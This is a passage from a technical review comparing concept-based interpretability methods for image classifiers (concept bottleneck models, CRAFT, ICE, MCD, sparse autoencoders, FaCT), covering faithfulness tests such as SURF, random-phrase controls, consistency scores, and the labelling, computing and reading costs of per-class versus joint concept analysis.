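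The deletion test also needs a control, because blacking out any part of a picture may change a score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared relevant with irrelevant regions and found almost no difference for Label-Free CBM, so that model's concept scores depend largely on something other than the named part. Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts of birds to test the concept embedding model and found that human labels don't prevent this problem either.

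Jeon and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were in the picture. On CUB, it confirmed 45% of these concepts for Label-Free CBM, 68% for VLG-CBM and 77% for LCBM. If GPT-4o judged correctly, more than half of the main concepts behind Label-Free CBM's bird classifications were absent from the photograph. VLG-CBM did better here than in the deletion test. It mostly uses concepts that are present, but it doesn't seem to detect them from the right part of the image.

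### Replacing the concepts with random phrases

To test whether high accuracy shows that a model's concepts make sense, Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, replaced the concepts of CLIP-based bottleneck models with random phrases from a dictionary. They compared these models with LaBo, a bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model, and with a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings.

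| | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

On ImageNet, random phrases did as well as chosen concepts because there were more phrases than embedding dimensions. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. With enough different sums, the classifier can recover those numbers, whatever the phrases mean.

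For example, suppose two random phrases have the text embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), ignoring the usual scaling to length 1, and an image has the embedding (3, 1). The concept scores are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. If an ordinary classifier computes the zebra logit as twice the first number in the image embedding plus the second, it gets 2×3 + 1 = 7. The bottleneck model gets the same logit by giving the concept scores weights of 1.5 and 0.5, since 1.5×4 + 0.5×2 = 7. These weights reproduce the classifier's logit for every image, whatever the two phrases mean.

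On CUB, with fewer concepts than embedding dimensions, the chosen concepts were 13 points better than random phrases, so their content mattered. On CIFAR-10, random phrases came close even with only 60 concepts, because telling ten classes apart doesn't require the whole embedding. Accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence that LaBo's concepts are right, though the test doesn't show that they are wrong.

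Wang and Paschke's own model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts. An image of a cat might pass from "animal" to "domesticated animal" to "cat", without using concepts reserved for vehicles. With the same total of 1,000 concepts on ImageNet, random phrases reached 69.6% and chosen concepts 72.9%, so the choice of concepts mattered more than in the flat models. The tree doesn't ensure that the concepts in an explanation appear in the image. One explanation for a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks" that the photograph didn't show.

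De Santis and colleagues found a more serious failure in VLG-CBM, which normally looks for a concept only in images of the classes assigned to it. On CUB, it almost matched the original network while using only one or two concepts per prediction, and did equally well when random words replaced the concepts. If the detector can mark a word as present only in crow photographs, learning that word is almost the same as learning to recognise crows. Class-level concept labels caused the same problem in the first bottleneck models, although VLG-CBM's detector examines each image separately.

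When the detector had to search all images for each concept, VLG-CBM's accuracy fell with both real concepts and random words, and real concepts were slightly more accurate than random words when explanations used few concepts. M-CBM was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words when explanations used three to five concepts, but about equally accurate with either when they used ten or more.

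## Tests of per-class against joint analysis

A per-class explanation can be exact for images of its own class and wrong for images of another. For example, a network might have three-dimensional embeddings in which the directions e₁, e₂ and e₃ represent a mane, stripes and orange fur. Zebra photographs use only e₁ and e₂, and tiger photographs use only e₂ and e₃. Separate analyses produce a dictionary of mane and stripes for zebras and a dictionary of stripes and orange fur for tigers. Together these contain four vectors because stripes appear twice, whereas a joint dictionary needs only three.

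Suppose a tiger photograph has the embedding (0, 1, 2), and the last layer's weights are (1, 1, −1) for zebra and (−1, 1, 1) for tiger.

| | Mane | Stripes | Orange fur | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit from the joint concepts | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Zebra logit from the zebra concepts | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Tiger logit from the joint concepts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tiger logit from the tiger concepts | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

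The network's zebra logit is −1, but the zebra concepts give +1. They omit orange fur, which is the evidence against "zebra", because no zebra photograph contains any. The per-class explanation still ranks tiger first, but it shrinks tiger's lead from 4 to 2 and doesn't show that orange fur counts against zebras. Testing the zebra concepts on zebra photographs would not reveal the error, since mane and stripes give the exact logit for those photographs.

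Combining the tiger dictionary with the zebra weights, as in the basketball and volleyball comparison, would avoid the error here, but explanations from per-class methods don't normally include this calculation.

### SURF: errors on every class

Kumar and Ahuja developed SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) to measure errors of this kind. They found that each new method for discovering concepts came with a new test of faithfulness, and that most of these tests delete concepts. They consider deletion unreliable for two reasons. First, setting a concept to zero may leave part of it in place or disturb other concepts, so it is unclear what value means "absent". Second, the altered embedding may be unlike anything the network normally computes, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network treats real images.

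A deletion test on concepts from the penultimate layer checks only the order in which an importance measure ranks them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that any measure that ranks these concepts by their contribution to the logit gets the best possible deletion score, even if its values are far too large or too small.

SURF instead calculates the logit of every class from the explanation. For a class with k concepts, its surrogate is

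logit ≈ α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ

plus the last layer's constant for that class. The numbers p₁, …, pₖ are the amounts of the class's concepts in the image, and α₁, …, αₖ are their importances. Both come from the method under test, so the surrogate has nothing to train. SURF then reports two errors:

- **Logit error:** the average absolute difference between the real and the calculated logits, over all images and all classes.
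- **Probability error:** half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and the calculated probabilities, averaged over all images. It lies between 0 and 1.

For the tiger photograph, the per-class explanation is wrong by 2 on the zebra logit and by 0 on the tiger logit, so the average logit error is 1. The network gives zebra a probability of 0.02, and the explanation gives it 0.12. The tiger probability is also off by 0.10, so the average probability error is 0.10.

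Kumar and Ahuja report errors in both logits and probabilities because either measure can miss a fault. Logits have no fixed scale, and averaging their errors over a hundred classes makes a large error on the predicted class look small. Probabilities depend mostly on the highest logits, so an explanation can get the probabilities nearly right even when its logits for all the unlikely classes are wrong.

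### A check with random explanations

The researchers tested whether SURF detects bad explanations by using explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The perfect explanation was the last layer itself, with one concept per class. The direction of the class's weights served as the concept vector and their length as the importance. To make worse explanations, they replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the vectors as well.

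They scored the three explanations with SURF and with the surrogates from the ICE and ConceptSHAP papers. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate rebuilds the embedding and passes it through the last layer. It never uses the importances, so it can't be used to detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate, which has about a million parameters, gave the completely random explanation the best score of the three. SURF was bound to do well on the perfect explanation because its formula is the same as the last layer's, so the more useful result is that its error rose when only the importances were random.

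When SURF's surrogate was given random importances, it still picked the same class as the network for 97.5% of the images, although its probabilities were badly wrong. Agreement on the top class is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. ConceptSHAP's completeness score has the same weakness.

### Seven methods on Caltech-101

For the main benchmark, each per-class method found five concepts for each of the 101 classes, 505 in total. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 joint concepts, with five active at a time. ConceptSHAP, the other joint method, learned only 100 vectors because its Shapley values take a lot of computation. Kumar and Ahuja kept the five most important of these vectors for each class. They sorted the training images by the network's predictions and measured the errors on new images, with all classes equally represented. CDISCO, a per-class method from 2023,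 finds its vectors with singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis.

| Method | Analysis | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | joint | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | per-class | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | per-class | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | per-class | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
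| CRAFT | per-class | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | joint | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | per-class | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The sparse autoencoder had about half the error of HU-MCD, the best per-class method, on both measures. On average, its explanations still put a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

They give two reasons. The first is that, as in the zebra example, a dictionary learned from one class's images describes images of other classes badly, so the first class's logit is wrong on those images. They expect this to be worse for ICE and CRAFT, which have to describe an embedding from another class without negative coefficients. The second reason is that most methods don't aim to reproduce the logits. MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them exactly, but only by including the remainder, which Kumar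 and Ahuja set to zero because a reader can't interpret it.

### How much of the difference comes from joint analysis

ConceptSHAP also shares concepts across classes, but its error was more than twice MCD's and close to that of a random explanation, so sharing concepts is not enough. One likely cause is that ConceptSHAP chooses its vectors to work with its trained surrogate, which SURF leaves out. Each class's explanation also uses only five of the joint dictionary's 100 vectors, so much of the evidence is again missing.

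MCD's result shows that a per-class method can make up some of the difference with larger concepts, since five subspaces can describe far more of an embedding than five vectors can. The autoencoder can use any of its 505 vectors for any logit, whereas ICE can use only the five that belong to the class. The autoencoder's explanation of a logit can therefore be larger, even though both methods have the same total number of vectors.

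The methods also measure importance in different units. Kumar and Ahuja gave MCD's directions the importance w·v, but CRAFT uses Sobol indices and ICE uses TCAV scores, neither of which measures how much a concept adds to a logit. This probably explains why CRAFT picked the right class for 90.6% of the images but had a probability error of 0.878. An explanation that gives all 101 classes the same probability has an error of 0.88 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.89. SURF's penalty for such numbers is appropriate if readers are supposed to calculate logits from them, but it reveals little about the concept vectors.

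The ranking also changes with the network. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the test on two others, without HU-MCD, which needs a modified architecture.

| Method | VGG11: probability error | VGG11: same top class | InceptionV3: probability error | InceptionV3: same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| MCD | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| ICE | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
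| CRAFT | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.884 | 1.1% | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| CDISCO | 0.936 | 0.4% | 0.847 | 1.5% |

On VGG11, ICE overtook MCD and came close to the autoencoder. It also picked the network's class much more often than the autoencoder did, and MCD did so on both networks. The autoencoder's lead was clearest in the logit error, which was 0.47 on VGG11 and 0.35 on InceptionV3, compared with 1.95 and 2.76 for MCD, the next best. This fits the first of the two reasons, since missing evidence against a class should show up most in an average over all classes. The per-class methods were sometimes better for a user who only wants to know why the network chose its top class.

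Two further tasks make it harder to credit joint analysis alone for the autoencoder's advantage. On CelebA, where a network answers yes or no for attributes of a face, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the answers, compared with the autoencoder's 81.9%, and had the lower logit error. In the other task, a network estimates a person's age. Because there is only one output, every method learns its concepts from all the images, and per-class and joint analysis are the same. The autoencoder's explanations still missed the network's estimate by only 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 for CDISCO's, so some of its advantage over CDISCO must come from something other than joint analysis.

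As concepts were added, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. In the zebra example, more zebra concepts would never help, because no zebra photograph shows orange fur. But real photographs of one class probably contain traces of many features that matter to other classes, and MCD's large subspaces may pick these up.

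A direct test would run one algorithm, such as the NMF in ICE and CRAFT, once on each class and once on all classes together, with the same network, number of vectors and rule for importance. Kumar and Ahuja didn't run this test. Their benchmark compares whole methods, so it can't isolate the effect of joint analysis. It also covers only the last layer, where f is linear.

### Three ways to build a per-class dictionary

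How much the algorithm matters by itself is clear from a comparison within single classes. Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), k-means and NMF to ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each. They used the layer before the last in three networks. For ResNet-50 the results were as follows, and lower is better in every row except the second:

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
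|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, relative to the embedding | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Coefficients equal to zero | 0% | 95% | 44% |
| Change in the concepts between subsets of images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the distributions of real and rebuilt embeddings | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a rebuilt embedding to the nearest real one | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs embeddings most accurately, but it uses every concept for every image, and its concepts change most when the images change. K-means is the most stable, but it allows only one concept per embedding. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise. The methods ranked in the same order by reconstruction error in all three networks. Even PCA's reconstructions differed from the original embeddings by about half the length of the originals, so every method failed to capture a large part of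 the embedding.

The ranking may not carry over to joint analysis. PCA's vectors must be at right angles to each other, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues doubt that this restriction suits the variation within a single class near the end of a network. They suggest it could be of interest when studying all classes at once, but they didn't test this.

They also used per-class dictionaries to study mistakes. A network had classified an orange and a cathedral roof as lemons, the orange because of its peel texture and the roof because of its wedge shape. The lemon concepts showed what had raised the lemon logit, but not why the orange logit was lower.

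### FaCT's consistency score

A dictionary can reproduce the logits even if nobody recognises its concepts. One sign of a recognisable concept is that it responds to the same thing in different images. Human-drawn masks test this poorly for a large dictionary, because they cover only the parts that somebody outlined. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found FaCT concepts for a ship's mast and for the blaze on a dog's face, neither of which had a matching mask.

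Their consistency score replaces the masks with embeddings from DINOv2:

1. Compute a DINOv2 embedding for every pixel of an image, and subtract the average over the dataset.
2. Average the embeddings of the pixels, weighted by the concept's heatmap. The result describes what the concept responds to in this image.
3. Repeat this for other images that activate the concept, and compute the cosine similarity for every pair of images. Pairs with strong activations count more.
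4. Subtract the result for a random concept, whose heatmaps highlight random regions.

The subtraction in the last step is necessary for a fair comparison, because without it a per-class method would score high on consistency even if its concepts were meaningless. A concept from a per-class method appears only in images of its class, and regions of zebra photographs resemble each other more than they resemble regions of taxi photographs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that random concepts had a consistency of 0.0005 when the images came from all of ImageNet, but 0.40 on average when they came from a single class.

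Suppose a zebra concept has a raw consistency of 0.70 and a joint concept has 0.45. After the subtraction, the zebra concept scores 0.30 and the joint one still scores about 0.45, which reverses their order. But the correction may go too far at the top of the scale. The raw value can't exceed 1, so a flawless per-class concept scores only about 0.6, while a joint one can come close to 1. Dividing by the largest possible gain over chance would give both the same maximum.

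In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had an average consistency score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's single units. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT, which had 16 concepts per class. But as in the SURF benchmark, the two methods differed in more than whether they analysed classes separately or together. CRAFT explained an ordinary ResNet-50 and FaCT a B-cos version, and their heatmaps came from different procedures. CRAFT's heatmaps were enlarged from a coarse grid, which blurs the region that the score averages over.

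The score agreed fairly well with participants' ratings of concepts in FaCT's user study. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 participants and above 0.7 for 20 of them. The participants rated only FaCT concepts and single units, so the study can't show whether the correction for per-class concepts matches human judgment.

### Autoencoder concepts compared with human labels

Consistent concepts need not match features that people have names for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using the 312 labelled attributes in the CUB bird dataset and the 80 labelled object types in COCO. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 concepts, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

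For each human label, their method finds the autoencoder concept whose active images best match the labelled images, as measured by the F1 score. An autoencoder may split one feature across several concepts, so the method can also combine up to three. Suppose 100 photographs have the label "red wing". One concept is active in 50 of them and nowhere else, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. A second concept is active in 40 of the other 50 and in 10 photographs without the label. Combining the two covers 90 of the 100 labelled photographs and raises the score to 0.9. Combinations consistently matched the labels better than single concepts.

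A larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. FaCT's score similarly subtracts the score of a random concept.

A concept that matches "red wing" might still be responding to the species that have red wings rather than to the wing colour, as the concept predictors trained on class-level labels did. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, or to remove one kind of object from a COCO scene. This gave 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Changing a plain breast to a spotted one should switch on the concept matched to "spotted breast" and switch off the one matched to "plain breast".

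For example, if the spotted concept switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, its change is +0.55. If the plain concept switches on in 10 and off in 50, its change is −0.40. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.95. People checked every edited scene and rejected 36% of those that had passed an automatic check. They checked only some of the edited bird pictures, and the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the unchecked ones are faulty.

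Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than untrained ones and random activations in both the matching test and the editing test. Three existing metrics failed this check on at least one dataset. One of them, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the images that activate a concept resemble each other, and it hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. FaCT's consistency score uses a similar idea but wasn't part of the comparison.

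The dictionary with the best matches didn't always respond best to edits. On CUB, the top-k autoencoder's matches improved up to 2,048 concepts, but its response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On COCO, the response to edits grew until the dictionary had roughly 500 to 1,000 concepts, then declined for three of the four types. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to FaCT, whose 16,384 concepts come from far more data. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and the autoencoders received one embedding for each, which may have been too few to learn 4,096 concepts.

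All the autoencoders matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on those labels to detect each attribute. The embeddings therefore contain information about the attributes that the autoencoders don't isolate, and concept labels still give better detectors for concepts chosen in advance. The study included no per-class dictionaries, but the same tests could be applied to them, for instance by matching the concepts CRAFT finds for one bird species with the attributes labelled in its photographs.

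### Reconstruction and what people understand

Labels can't settle whether a concept outside the list makes sense to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model as a stand-in for a person:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid, and let a captioning model describe the colours, shapes and textures in every square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a concept, along with the concept's activation in each square. The model writes a short explanation, such as "branches".
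3. Give it the captions from five other strongly activating images and five random ones, without the activations. Using its explanation, the model predicts the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A concept gets a high score if a short description of it is enough to predict where it will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues averaged this score over the concepts of each of 27 autoencoders, which covered three autoencoder types, three image encoders and three datasets (CUB, Caltech-101 and 100 classes of ImageNet). The autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the embeddings, but their average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The autoencoder that scored 0.02 explained 95% of the variance.

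The researchers also compared six other common metrics, including reconstruction quality, the monosemanticity score and how similar the concept vectors are to each other. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected in theory. So a joint dictionary may reconstruct embeddings more accurately than a per-class one without being easier to understand.

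The evidence that the language model's score reflects human understanding is still thin. In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two concepts, "branches" and "water". Over the 14 images that allowed a comparison, the model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The model predicted the activations better than the average participant for both concepts. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the model's score for one of the autoencoders fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the captions describe. A low score may also come from a caption that left out the relevant detail, even if a person looking at the images might easily recognise the concept.

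## What each choice costs in labels, computing and reading

Neither per-class nor joint analysis did better in every test, so the choice between them may depend on how much work people do to label concepts and read the results, and how much computing the search for concepts takes. Published figures cover only parts of this work, so the tables separate reported figures from calculated ones.

### The labelling budget

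Labelling concepts once per species takes far fewer judgments than labelling them on every photograph. In the bird dataset CUB, marking 312 attributes on each of the 11,788 photographs takes 312 × 11,788 = 3,677,856 judgments, while marking 112 concepts once for each of the 200 species takes 112 × 200 = 22,400. Part of this difference comes from the shorter list, but with 112 concepts in both cases, labelling every photograph still takes 59 times as many judgments. At an assumed two seconds per judgment, labelling the photographs would then take 733 hours and labelling the species 12.

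Using class-level labels didn't reduce the annotation work for CUB, because Koh and colleagues calculated them from the crowd workers' image-level labels. A new project could avoid labelling individual images only if someone knew the classes well enough to label them directly.

TCAV needs far fewer labels. Ghorbani and colleagues write that its score works well with 10 to 20 example pictures per concept, so 112 concepts would take at most 2,240 pictures. Finding a suitable picture takes longer than answering yes or no, however. These are the calculated totals for a list of 112 concepts:

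| Annotation | CUB (11,788 images, 200 classes) | ImageNet (1.28 million images, 1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Image-level concept labels | 1.3 million | 143 million |
| Class-level concept labels | 22,400 | 112,000 |
| TCAV, 20 pictures per concept | 2,240 | 2,240 |

Adding classes increases the number of class-level labels. The number of image-level labels grows only if the new classes add images, and the number of pictures TCAV needs doesn't change. In practice, ImageNet would also need a longer list of concepts, since 112 features of birds don't describe vehicles.

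Machine labels are cheap by comparison. M-CBM's language model labels about 1,000 images for $0.14, so 3.68 million labels would cost about $515 at the same rate. Naming concepts costs less in total. Choi and Lim paid about $7 for 3,103 names, or about a quarter of a cent each.

These figures don't include checking the results. To see whether the names depended on the model, Choi and Lim had a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, describe the same concepts. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of names was 0.75 in CLIP's text embeddings and 0.86 in OpenAI's. For one concept, GPT-4o wrote "knitted fringe" and LLaVA-NeXT wrote only "textured". Two models can also give the same wrong name, so a person should still check a sample. Checking 100 names at one minute each would take less than two hours.

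### Computing one class at a time

A per-class method analyses each class independently, so a user can spread the runs over several computers or skip classes that don't matter. Akash and colleagues timed three methods on an RTX A4500 workstation graphics card, using a ResNet-34 and 25 concepts per class.

| Step | Time per class (reported) | Time for 1,000 classes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT: factorisation | 0.50 s | 8 minutes |
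| FACE: factorisation | 2.60 s | 43 minutes |
| LAD: finding the concept vectors | 0.03 s | 30 seconds |
| LAD: scoring images with CLIP | 6.45 s | 1.8 hours |
| LAD: writing the phrases | 15 s | 4.2 hours |

LAD finds its vectors fastest because CLIP's scores fix the coefficients in advance, but computing those scores brings its total to about six hours for 1,000 classes. Users compute the scores only once and can save time by drawing the red circles on a coarser grid. For 32 images, a 7×7 grid took 1.9 seconds and a 14×14 grid took 6.4 seconds.

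The scoring time in the table also seems to cover only about 32 images per class. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300, so scoring all of them would take roughly 40 times as long. None of the times includes calculating concept importance.

ACE needs more computing before clustering because it runs the network on every segment. Its 50 photographs per class give 7,250 segments, or 7.25 million for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At 1,000 images per second, roughly the speed that Akash and colleagues measured for CLIP, this would take about two hours.

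Users may also have to rerun a method to find a suitable number of concepts. *CENDRe* (2026), which extracts concepts from networks for time series, compares methods that set this number automatically with methods that try five different numbers. The automatic methods were six to nine times faster.

### Computing all classes together

Choi and Lim trained their sparse autoencoder on ImageNet with one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Each training step used 64 images and took 0.79 seconds. Five passes through the 1.28 million images took 5 × 1,280,000 / 64 = 100,000 steps, or about 22 hours.

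This calculated time doesn't include computing the embeddings. CLIP produces 257 embeddings per image, each with 1,024 numbers. Storing them all at two bytes per number would take about 670 gigabytes.

Twenty-two hours is about 160 times as long as CRAFT's eight minutes, but they were measured on different graphics cards, networks and amounts of data. An autoencoder for the last layer needs only one embedding per image instead of 257, which would cut training to about five minutes if the time fell in proportion. The layer and the number of images may affect computing time more than whether classes are analysed separately or together. For a question about zebras alone, however, CRAFT needs only half a second of factorisation, while an autoencoder has to learn the whole dictionary first.

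*ECLAD* (2022) introduces a method that analyses classes together and groups pixels instead of patches. It enlarges the activation maps of several layers to image size, so that every pixel has its own list of numbers, then clusters the pixels of all images with k-means. Relating the resulting concepts to the classes takes additional work. The experiments used up to 200 images per class and ten concepts for the whole dataset.

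To measure importance, ECLAD runs the network on every image once for each combination of concept and class. Ten concepts and 1,000 classes would require 10,000 runs per image. With 200 images per class, the total would be two billion runs, which would take 23 days at 1,000 runs per second.

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to one run per image. Its score combines the differences between all pairs of logits into a single number and measures how strongly a concept's pixels affect that number. The same 200,000 images would take a little over three minutes. But each concept gets only one importance score for the whole classifier, so a user can't see whether stripes matter more for classifying zebras or tigers.

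A linear last layer avoids this trade-off. The importance w·v takes one dot product per concept and class, and the user calculates it once rather than for every image. Ten concepts and 1,000 classes need only 10,000 dot products.

Computing ConceptSHAP's exact Shapley values for m concepts requires 2ᵐ completeness scores, one for each possible set of concepts. In its experiments, *ECLAD* instead estimated the values from 100 random samples per concept.

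| Concepts | Sets for the exact calculation | Samples for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |
| 53 | 9 quadrillion | 5,300 |

Sampling hardly reduces the number of calculations when there are ten concepts, but the exact calculation is infeasible with the 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found for their animal classifier.

Explaining individual images can also become slow when there are many classes. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) describes a concept bottleneck model whose explanations compare the predicted class with every other class. For N concepts and C classes, this takes 2(C − 1)N calculations per image. With 100 concepts, that is 600 calculations for four classes and 199,800 for 1,000 classes.

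On a test set of cats, dogs and cars, these explanations took 3 seconds in total, while SHAP, a general method that estimates Shapley values, took 257 seconds, about 85 times as long. On PASCAL-Part, these explanations took 2,341 seconds and SHAP took 7,208, only about 3 times as long.

### Adding a class

Suppose a developer adds "leopard" to the classifier for zebras, tigers, school buses and taxis. If the developer retrains the whole network, the embeddings change and every dictionary is out of date, whether per-class or joint. If the developer only adds weights for leopards to the last layer, the old dictionaries still describe the old classes, and a per-class method needs one new run, on leopard photographs.

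With a joint dictionary, the developer first has to check whether the existing concepts can describe the new class, leopards. If they can, the developer only has to calculate each concept's importance to that class. But the dictionary might, for example, miss 35% of a typical leopard embedding, compared with 10% of a typical tiger embedding, perhaps because it has no concept for spots. The developer would then have to retrain it with leopard photographs included. Since two training runs can produce different concepts, the old names and comparisons might no longer apply. Keeping the old vectors and training only a few extra ones might avoid this.

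Kumar and Ahuja kept the classes fixed in their benchmark, so it doesn't show how often a joint dictionary can describe a new class.

### The reading budget

Separate concept lists are easy to read when there are only a few classes. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, CRAFT's lists for "church" and "garbage truck" clearly have nothing in common: the first contains a vault, a cross and stained glass, and the second contains a dumpster, a truck door and a two-wheeler.

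ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. With ten concepts per class, each pair of classes has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of concepts to compare, or about 50 million in total. A computer can calculate that many cosines quickly, but a person who spent five seconds on each comparison would need almost eight years without a break.

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer* partly because the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes. They run ACE on ImageNet, with ten concepts per class by default, and remove concepts whose TCAV scores fail a t-test. They then cluster the rest so that users can browse groups of similar concepts before opening individual ones. For example, white wolves and Samoyed dogs both have a concept for white fur, which may help explain why a network confuses them.

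A joint dictionary needs no matching, but its table can be enormous. FaCT's largest dictionaries have 16,384 concepts, which makes 16.4 million entries for 1,000 classes. These are the calculated amounts for 1,000 classes, with one minute of a person's time to name each concept:

| | Per-class, 10 concepts each | Joint, 3,103 concepts (ConceptScope) | Joint, 16,384 concepts (FaCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
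| Concepts to name | 10,000 | 3,103 | 16,384 |
| Time to name them | 167 hours | 52 hours | 273 hours |
| Entries for all classes | 10,000 | 3.1 million | 16.4 million |
| Work to compare two classes | match 100 pairs | subtract two columns | subtract two columns |

Choi and Lim found that about 20 concepts per class were much stronger than the rest, so they analysed only those. A reader who wants to understand one class can therefore skip the other entries in the joint dictionary and read a list about as long as CRAFT's usual 25. The joint dictionary saves time when the reader moves on to a second class, because some of that class's concepts will already be familiar.

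Choi and Lim kept about a tenth of their autoencoder's 32,768 concepts. They discarded those that never became strongly active, and those with a high average activity over the whole dataset, because they found them hard to interpret. Discarding the second group could also remove properties that many classes share, such as blur, which Dreyer and colleagues found to affect predictions.

Analysing classes together can give short results when there are few classes. Posada-Moreno and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from a network that sorts glass-fibre textiles into six classes. Only five mattered, and the other 15 had importances below 0.01. Three of the five represented missing binding threads, threads 11 millimetres apart and threads 22 millimetres apart, which distinguish three of the classes. A textile inspection expert could compare these concepts with the features he looked for himself.

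A short list of concepts can also hide differences. In another *ECLAD* experiment, on metal castings, a single concept covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges. This shows that the network responds to defects, but a developer who wanted to know how it treats scratches would need more specific concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja point out that people can hold only a few items in working memory, while researchers usually set the number of concepts arbitrarily. Even 25 concepts per class is close to the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. Whether classes are analysed separately or together, showing only the most important concepts saves reading but leaves out part of the evidence.

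### The main methods side by side

In this table, "sorted images" means images grouped by class, for example by the classifier's own predictions.

| Method | Annotation | Unit of analysis | What grows with the number of classes | Comparison between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | concept masks | joint | nothing | no, since it doesn't link units to classes |
| TCAV | example pictures of each concept | per-class | one score per concept and class | yes, but scores ignore the size of the effect |
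| Concept bottleneck model, image-level labels | concept labels for every training image, class labels | joint | images to label, weights | yes, if scores depend on the named concepts |
| Concept bottleneck model, class-level labels | concept labels for every class, class labels | joint | concept labels, weights | unreliable if concepts encode the class |
| ACE | sorted images | per-class | runs and lists of concepts | only after matching |
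| ICE, CRAFT, FACE, MCD, HU-MCD | sorted images | per-class | runs and lists of concepts | only after matching |
| LAD | class names, sorted images | per-class | phrases, CLIP scores and runs | by phrase, but with separate vectors |
| ConceptSHAP | class labels | joint | one set of Shapley values per class | yes, but values don't show the direction of the effect |
| ECLAD | sorted images | joint | network runs per image | yes with the original score, no with the faster one |
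| Sparse autoencoder | none | joint | training images, one column of importances per class | yes, within one dictionary |
| FaCT | none for the dictionary | joint | training images, contributions per class | yes, with exact contributions to each logit |
| Label-Free CBM | class names, class labels | joint | phrases and weights | yes, if CLIP's scores fit the concepts |
| M-CBM | class labels, machine-made concept labels | joint | training images and weights | yes, if the machine-made labels are right |
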